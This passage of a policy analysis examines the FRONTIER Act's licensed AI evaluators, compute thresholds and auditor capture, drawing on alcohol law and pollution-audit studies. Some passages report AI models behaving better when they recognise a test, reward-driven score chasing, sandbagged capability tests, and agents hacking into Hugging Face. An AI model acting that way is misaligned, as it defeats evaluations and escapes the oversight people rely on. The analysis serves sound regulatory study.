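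The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, but the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives describes the IVO system in enough detail to compare it with alcohol law.

| Feature | Alcohol wholesalers | IVOs under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled custom | Many states make producers sell through them | The very largest developers must hire one |
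| Licence to enter | Compulsory | Compulsory, with no limit on the number |
| Protection from dismissal | Franchise laws, in nearly every state for beer | None |
| Protection from lawsuits | None in franchise laws | Immunity from claims over catastrophic harm, with one narrow exception |
| Fixed territory | Compulsory in some states | None, but states may not add audit duties of their own |
| Organised lobby | National and state trade associations | No association of licensed IVOs, since none has a federal licence yet |

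### Guaranteed customers

The largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO once the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take a client. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, so it's possible that nobody would qualify in the early years.

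An IVO could require its client to buy more work by reporting more often than the bill's minimum, subject to the Under Secretary's regulations. If it charged for each report, it could raise its income by moving from two reports a year to twelve. The client's main defence would be to hire a different IVO.

The idea began as a voluntary one. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for IVOs, describes companies choosing verification to earn public trust and a clearer legal position. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut enacted a similar pilot in 2026, in which certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

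When certification is voluntary, an IVO has to offer something worth buying. But certification could become compulsory in practice if courts and insurers began to treat uncertified companies as careless.

### Who could get a licence

An applicant would have to show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The plan would have to cover the applicant's tests, the qualifications of its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate.

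The July bill sets no limit on the number of licences. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five IVOs, which is reasonable for an experiment. If the state made the pilot permanent and kept the limit, it would shut out a sixth applicant no matter how good its tests were, much as the distillers' code of 1933 shut out new distilleries.

Even without a limit, small evaluators might struggle to get a licence. A university laboratory might be excellent at testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but lack the staff to judge a developer's whole safety programme. It could work as an IVO's subcontractor, but the IVO would hold the contract with the developer and take responsibility for the report. The laboratory would then resemble a small brewery that can reach bars only through a wholesaler. It could still sell voluntary tests or compete for the annual compliance audits,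 which don't require an IVO licence.

A licence would also bring access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gets early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as well as computing credits from the developers it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Organisations without such relationships often can't get full access. The bill would require a developer to give its IVO access to its records, staff and systems, while an unlicensed researcher would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

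King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, expects former engineers from AI companies to help set up IVOs. An Under Secretary who applies the independence requirement strictly might reject firms with such connections and end up with only two or three IVOs, while a lenient one might license firms that are too close to their clients.

The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but it doesn't specify who may sit on them. Unless the regulations forbid it, people from existing IVOs could advise on whether to license their competitors.

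### Immunity from lawsuits

If a model caused a catastrophe, victims or their families could sue the licensed IVO that assessed it only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases use. An IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be held liable for wilful misconduct.

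Suppose an IVO deliberately hides a model's hacking ability, and the model later destroys $3 billion worth of computer systems without hurting anyone. The owners of those systems could not sue it for their losses. The Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's licence, and general laws against lying to the government would presumably still apply.

The immunity has a sensible purpose. The bill counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, and few evaluation firms could pay a judgment that large. Without immunity, perhaps only very large firms would risk becoming IVOs. But the bill does not clearly extend the immunity to subcontractors, so the university laboratory might face lawsuits that the IVO would not.

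AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers would then assess the risk, and an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, praised the bill and called for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes." Under the July text, that accountability would come almost entirely from the threat of losing a licence.

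### When an IVO would lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that new technology has made its methods obsolete. This is a direct safeguard against hardening, and franchise laws have no equivalent. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan and a loss of independence.

An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception rewards honest warnings, but also gives an IVO a reason to recommend every precaution it can think of, whether or not each is worthwhile.

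The safeguard works only if an official looks for obsolete methods. The bill requires a yearly review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks, but sets no schedule for checking IVOs' methods. Its July text also gives the new Under Secretary no funding comparable to the $100 million a year that the June draft authorised for the Commerce Department's CAISI, which would have overseen the IVOs.

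*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, as saying that without federal workers to enforce the June draft, "it's just words on paper". That criticism applies more strongly to the July version.

A shortage of IVOs could also make revocation impractical. Suppose six developers must hire an IVO and only two exist, each with three clients and both using the same outdated test. If the Under Secretary revoked both licences, all six developers would lack the IVO the law requires, and each could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill gives them no explicit grace period. Revoking one licence would only send three developers to the other IVO, which uses the same test. An official might reasonably leave both licences alone, even if neither IVO had lobbied for this.

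The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs and on any barriers to entering the market. It would also recommend changes to the law.

The GAO's first report might come too early to reveal much. If an identical bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the first suitable IVO got its licence on March 1, 2028, developers would have until March 1, 2029 to hire one. The report would be due on July 1, 2028, eight months before that deadline. The GAO would have more to examine in later reports, but Congress could ignore them.

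### Protection from dismissal could come later

The July bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a critical report. The IVO must send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide the report by dismissing the IVO. But the developer could look for a more lenient IVO before the next report.

If this happened, Congress might require developers to show good cause for dismissing an IVO. The case for this protection would be stronger than the case for protecting wholesalers, since an evaluator that can lose a client for reporting problems may stop reporting them. IVOs could also make the wholesalers' argument about investment. An IVO that had spent $15 million on secure facilities and specialist staff for a single developer would lose much of that money if the developer left.

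The rule could protect the public or the IVO, depending on its details. Congress could forbid developers from dismissing an IVO during an assessment and require them to explain any later change to the Under Secretary. That would protect the IVO's judgement without giving it a lasting right to the client. Copying the terms of North Carolina's beer law would make it expensive to replace a bad IVO without improving safety.

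Such a rule could also grow, as North Carolina's did. IVOs might get one sooner than wholesalers, who waited decades. Frontier AI development is already concentrated, so IVOs could argue from the start that they need protection from powerful clients.

AI evaluators don't yet have an organised lobby to make that argument. Fathom spent two years developing the IVO model when no IVO had federally guaranteed income to defend. In Yandle's terms, the model already has Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds, but not yet bootleggers, who profit from it. Once licensed firms earn fees from compulsory assessments, they will have a reason to form an association and pay for its campaigns.

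### A national scheme

IVOs would have no territories, so any of them could work for any developer in the country. But the July bill would protect the federal system from state competition by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, verification, risk disclosure or incident reports. If Illinois decided that IVOs were missing a danger, it could not make developers hire a second kind of assessor. Connecticut's pilot might survive because certification there appears to be voluntary.

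The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws on AI development, but only for three years, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision. The sponsors responded by narrowing it but also dropped the three-year limit. Trahan's current version would remove much of this protection because it would not override stronger state laws.

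A single national scheme would be harder to evaluate than alcohol law. Burgdorf compared states with and without franchise laws, and Conlon and Rao compared Connecticut with Massachusetts. If the same IVO rules applied everywhere from the same date, researchers could not make a similar comparison within the United States. A state that required a different kind of assessment could show whether IVOs were overlooking something, but the July bill would prevent states from requiring one.

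A federal IVO system would also be harder to challenge in court. The Supreme Court struck down state alcohol rules because they conflicted with federal antitrust law or discriminated against other states' businesses. Neither argument would work well against a federal statute, because Congress can make exceptions to its own antitrust laws and the limit on discrimination applies only to states. IVOs that secretly agreed on fees could still break antitrust law, since the bill doesn't exempt them.

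On the other hand, reformers would need to persuade only one legislature. Congress could repeal a bad rule nationwide with one vote in each house and the president's signature. An IVO lobby could get a good rule repealed the same way.

### Evaluators don't carry the product

A wholesaler can add a markup to every case it resells, but an IVO could not mark up an AI model, because customers would still get it directly from the developer. In Connecticut, the wholesaler's margin was about a fifth of the shop price of a litre of spirits. If a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion paid an IVO $30 million a year, the fee would be 0.15 percent of its revenue, so even doubling it would barely affect what customers paid.

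High prices are therefore a much smaller danger in AI evaluation than in alcohol. Protecting IVOs would do most harm by keeping poor assessors in business, and customers might not notice the poor work until something went wrong.

The balance of power also differs. Olson's theory helps explain why alcohol wholesalers could win against households that each lost a few dollars. An IVO that wanted higher fees would face a handful of very rich developers with their own lawyers and lobbyists. An IVO with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. Few wholesalers depend so heavily on a small brewery, though some depend on a giant one.

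Developers are thus more likely to capture IVOs than to be harmed by the IVOs' protected status. Both could gain from a weak system in which the IVO collects a fee and the developer gets an approving report. The public would bear the risk, and most people would know little about assessment methods, just as Connecticut's drinkers know little about post-and-hold rules.

King expects competition to prevent this, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent IVO and a bad one can lose its licence. Slow IVOs would probably lose business, but it is less clear that lenient ones would, since developers might prefer them.

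AI changes so quickly that a set of tests may need replacing within a year, whereas a wholesaler's warehouse can stay useful for decades. Newcomers with better tests should therefore find it easier to compete on technical quality. They might still lose to existing IVOs, whose licences, security arrangements and knowledge of their clients would be more durable advantages.

### Would the rules keep new developers out?

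Critics of AI licensing have usually worried that it would protect the leading developers rather than evaluators. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a licence to develop AI would shield those companies from competition. Established companies can pay for the lawyers and tests, and survive the delays, that might defeat a newcomer. This argument applies to the 2023 Blumenthal proposal to license developers.

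It fits the FRONTIER Act less well, because the bill licenses evaluators and places the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", Ripon Advance reported. The June version applied IVO audits to large frontier developers, which the Washington Examiner described as those with more than $500 million in revenue. In July the sponsors limited IVO assessments to the highest tier, whose revenue threshold is $5 billion.

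Even a $20 million assessment would equal only about 0.6 percent of the average yearly AI spending of a company that had just entered that tier.

The bill's lowest tier has no minimum revenue, and the bill counts the computing power used in a model's original training together with that used in any later modification. A small company that downloaded and retrained a frontier model might therefore count as a frontier developer, depending on how officials read the definition. It would then face the bill's basic reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Congress could remove this doubt by exempting small companies that make minor changes to someone else's model.

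Industry reaction has been mixed. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the July bill, including mandatory outside assessment. This was the first time the company had supported such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

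The most expensive duties would fall on the largest companies, including OpenAI, and spare smaller competitors, so this part of the bill would be a poor way for OpenAI to burden its rivals. OpenAI may have supported the requirement to head off a stricter law, or simply because it thought the requirement was right.

Other critics fear that licensing would be too easy on companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge that it could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on as before without real liability (*The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*).

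Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence. These informed opinions don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, but they too suggest that someone looking for capture in an IVO system should check for undemanding assessments as well as obstacles to new companies.

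The barrier argument is stronger against the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release. An established developer could keep selling its existing models while it waited for a decision, but a newcomer would have nothing to sell until its first model was approved.

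## How could an AI licence lose touch with the risk it was written for?

Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as directly as an inspector can measure the strength of beer. Licensing laws therefore rely on a stand-in that officials can check and that usually rises with the danger. Most use the amount of computing that goes into training a model, and others use the model's results on a test.

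Alcohol law also uses proxies for risk, such as the 3.2 percent limit on beer in 1933, but they become outdated far more slowly than a measure of computing does.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts

The July text from the U.S. House defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification.

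Compute has two advantages as a trigger for licensing. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before starting it, so the law can apply before the model exists. A large run is also hard to hide, because chips and electricity are expensive and buying them leaves records.

But the 10²⁶ figure may already be out of date. When Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without crossing 10²⁶. It also says that the California and New York laws use the same number.

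Anthropic seems to count compute much as the bill does. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the line.

If Anthropic's models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would count as a frontier developer under the bill, but its safety framework would only have to cover models above that threshold. Anthropic could later build an equally capable model with less compute, below the threshold, and leave it out of the framework. A company that always stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the bill, however large its revenue.

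The bill also doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer questions. Developers can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total.

### How fast the threshold drifts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models, then fitted this equation:

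capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. For frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, while *k* averaged 0.168. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is roughly 6. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

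The table applies this and other estimates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers, 2012–19) | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold (main estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 9-fold (alternative estimate) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
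| 50-fold (high end of the range) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |

The range is very wide because Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Two families implied gains of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implied about twentyfold, a result they distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. The alternative estimate is based on the models with the most efficient algorithms rather than the most capable ones, and it ranges from 3- to 40-fold.

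Older research found slower progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites an estimate that compute requirements halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

Another reason the three-year figures are less reliable than the one-year figures is that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed gains were the same at every scale. If gains are smaller in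 small runs, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will need more than 4.6 × 10²³ in three years.

Even so, all the estimates in the table except the lowest imply that models the threshold was meant to cover will soon fall below it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would drop below the threshold in a little over seven months.

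### A threshold that can only go up

Section 3(f) of the July bill requires the Under Secretary to review the compute threshold at least every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall 36-fold in two years. The threshold would then have to drop from 10²⁶ to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same capability.

The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold. Section 3(f) allows the regulator only to "increase" it, and the review need only cover whether an increase is warranted. Yet under the same section, the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. A regulator who concluded that the right level was 10²⁵ could only leave it at 10²⁶ and ask Congress to change the law.

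There are good reasons to let the regulator raise the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more organisations will be able to afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. A university might then cross the threshold with an inefficient model that is no more dangerous than many below it. Small developers also benefit from knowing that an official can't suddenly bring them under the law. But a compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and the bill doesn't let the regulator lower it to cover them.

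Whether the threshold should fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger hardly depends on how much better other models are, so the threshold should fall as models below it gain that capability. The answer is less clear for hacking, because a model that could break into most companies this year may be less of a threat next year if defenders have used better models to fix their software. A law aimed only at the most advanced models could reasonably keep its threshold steady or raise it.

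Anthropic has favoured a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to 机器之心. At sixfold a year, the lower threshold would add about fifteen months. The European Union already uses 10²⁵. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI rules have converged on how to govern developers but still differ on whom and what they cover.

### When a required test stops working

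The July bill leaves the choice of tests to the IVOs. This is sensible, because a test written into law could become obsolete even faster than a compute threshold.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, followed a typical course for a benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93 percent because some of the questions contain errors. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests that companies stopped reporting their MMLU scores because the scores had stopped improving.

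A more demanding test had the same problem in 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Suppose a licence required extra safeguards for any model that reached 16 hours. The test would still show which models had reached that threshold, but it couldn't distinguish a model that managed 20 hours from one that managed 200.

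This makes a test of ability less informative, but stronger models still face the extra safeguards. A test of good behaviour can fail more dangerously, because a high score allows the developer to release the model. A developer that knows the questions can, even without intending to cheat, train the model to answer them well without making it safer in other situations. Kaplan warned that a single badly designed reward among the thousands of exercises in Anthropic's reinforcement learning could teach a model to pursue high scores.

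A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic ran automated audits of four recent Claude models, with lower scores meaning less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. Kaplan described the evidence as preliminary. An official who saw only the scores would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5.2 was the safest of the four.

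Another gap is that rules requiring approval before release, like the MONITOR Act's, are written as if danger begins at release. In November, Anthropic had deployed its strongest model only internally. That model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. If such a model escaped control or helped to build a more dangerous successor, the harm could begin before anyone applied for approval. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

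### Would another measure be better?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that AI companies use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. It has some advantages as a legal trigger because it doesn't saturate as ordinary test scores do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

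But loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. For instance, a developer could make it look worse by changing how training ends, without hurting the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. Kaplan also feared that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Compute is the better trigger for a law, because the FRONTIER Act's count includes reinforcement learning and a developer can't change the total so easily.

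**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how such policies set thresholds for abilities like helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Kaplan wants companies to track a broad capability index alongside loss and more specific tests. A broad index can add new tests as models reach top scores on old ones, but it can also hide a specialised danger. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding, and worse at a test involving images, than their overall scores predicted. A model with mediocre overall scores could likewise be unusually good at biology.

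These tests need skilled staff and access to the model, and somebody has to decide which models to test. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play." A company can lower its score on a capability index by testing its model with poor tools or too little time. This is easier than weakening the product or lying, which Kaplan argued were the only ways to do it. An independent tester could reduce this problem by choosing the test conditions.

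Spending thresholds are easier to check because companies already keep accounts. They also capture work that a count of training compute leaves out. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

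The same figures show why spending is a poor measure of danger. A competitor that learned from OpenAI's results could skip much of the experimentation and build a similar model for a fraction of the cost. It might never spend $1 billion over three years, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act requires a company to hire an auditor. Developers could also try to classify AI costs as something else. Because the bill counts spending on security and evaluation, a company just under the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

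Regulators with discretion can deal with a model that no formula anticipated. According to the think tank Third Way, European officials can designate individual models below the 10²⁵ compute threshold as systemic risks based on their capabilities. A new California bill would go further by limiting the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to self-improving AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter (Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026)).

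A fixed definition in California law has already failed to cover a serious event. The state said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its 2025 AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An official with discretion could have demanded a report anyway.

Discretion is only as accurate as the official's information, though, and it is the easiest of these approaches to misuse for political ends. An official could spare a favoured company or single out a critic, as the Center for American Progress feared would happen under the White House's informal system. Requiring published reasons and allowing appeals would make favouritism harder but would also slow decisions.

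Another option is to drop the threshold for basic duties. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for standards that would apply to every AI company, with independent testing throughout a model's development. (Newsom has now signed SB 813, the IVO bill that had failed earlier.) No dangerous model would avoid these duties by falling below a threshold, but a start-up with a harmless product could face the costs of rules meant for companies like OpenAI.

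A combination of these measures would probably work better than any one alone. The regulator could use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models need a short capability test, then use the results to decide which developers face expensive duties. Small developers would pay for a test rather than a full assessment. This wouldn't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, so the regulator would still need some power to act on other evidence.

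*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting could leave serious risks unaddressed. Congress could reduce the risk of entrenchment without waiting by changing "increase" to "adjust" in section 3(f). The Under Secretary could then lower the compute threshold if models below it turned out to be dangerous, and small developers would have a chance to object before the change took effect.

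## Does it matter who pays the evaluator and how many there are?

A licensing rule that relies on tests also relies on whoever runs them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. Supporters expect competition to keep the IVOs honest and up to date. Fathom, which takes no donations from companies, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who keep improving their methods and lose their licences if their work fails. King adds that developers will avoid an IVO that charges more than its rivals.

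No IVO has a federal licence yet, so nobody can test this claim directly. But private inspectors have competed for clients in other industries for decades, and economists have measured how honest they were.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Farmers had sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), and the state's pollution board had too few staff to inspect every plant. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

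The system had strong safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and dozens of firms competed for the work. Supporters of IVOs rely on much the same protections, except for compulsory rotation.

The safeguards failed. A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

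Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board from 2009. It covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
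- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits rechecked a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

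The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that wouldn't attract attention. Some 73 percent of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

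The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some cheating probably continued, since 39 percent of the new system's particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 percent cut in air and water pollution, but only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant.

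The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely when it was less than 50 percent over. Honest reports on AI developers might likewise change little under the FRONTIER Act, which lists no penalty for ignoring an IVO's recommendation.

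Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still file a false report if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

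### What happened to the reform

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The pollution board approved the changes in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which took three years. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither auditors nor board officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed fee.

By 2019 the board still hadn't introduced on-site rechecks by outside experts. 3ie, which funded the original study, suggests the reason may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The experiment doesn't show whether random assignment and fixed fees work without the rechecks.

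In August 2025, sixteen years after the experiment began, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Project owners may therefore keep some control over who audits them.

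Gujarat's old system, like the proposed IVO system, legally required a company to buy an assessment from a licensed assessor of its choice. The big difference is that pollution is easy to measure again. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare its result with a numerical limit. An IVO weighing a model's benefits against its risks would have no such limit.

Rechecks would still work for parts of an AI assessment. If an IVO reported that a model failed 190 of 200 hacking tasks, a government team could rerun 40 of them on the same version of the model. A large gap between the results would suggest that the IVO had been careless or dishonest. Rechecks would be less useful for testing the IVO's overall judgement of the developer.

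### Emissions tests in New York

New York State lets drivers choose among licensed private garages for their emissions tests. Because the state restricts the price of a test, garages have to compete in other ways. A garage that passes a car that pollutes too much may keep a customer whose repairs and servicing are worth far more than the test.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition. Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time.

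These are correlations, but Bennett and colleagues found that differences between cars were very unlikely to explain them. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate. In a tailpipe test, for example, a dishonest mechanic can secretly substitute a cleaner car. Tougher standards may not help much if inspectors can do this. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

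Gujarat's experiment and New York both fixed prices but got opposite results. Plants in the experiment couldn't choose their auditor, whereas New York's drivers could choose their garage. Fixing IVOs' fees while letting developers choose among them could therefore lead IVOs to compete mainly on leniency. Leaving fees unregulated is also a problem, as Gujarat's cheap audits showed, so King's point about price is not entirely reassuring.

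A car's dirty exhaust mostly harms people other than the driver, but a stolen or uncontrolled model could ruin the company that built it. Some AI developers may want a strict IVO for that reason. However, an IVO would have far fewer clients than a garage, so it would feel more pressure to please each of them.

If the government licensed two to six IVOs, the market would be in the range where each new competitor made New York's garages more lenient. Garages and IVOs are too different for this to be a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that six IVOs would be more honest than two.

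### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975 American regulators began using ratings from officially recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Other rules came to depend on ratings too, so borrowers needed one to sell bonds to regulated investors. The borrowers usually chose and paid the agency themselves.

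More competition seems to have made credit ratings less reliable. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues describe another study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

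A third study, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared staff within a single agency. Those who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than those on the business side who issued the ratings. As in Gujarat, people in the same industry reported differently under different incentives.

Having fewer agencies doesn't solve the problem either. Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market can lead inspectors to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American history shows even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

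Rating agencies resemble IVOs more than garages do. They make complicated judgements about events that may never happen, and governments gave their opinions official weight. But thousands of borrowers have defaulted, so anyone can compare an agency's old ratings with what happened later. An IVO's record would be much harder to check, because AI catastrophes should be very rare.

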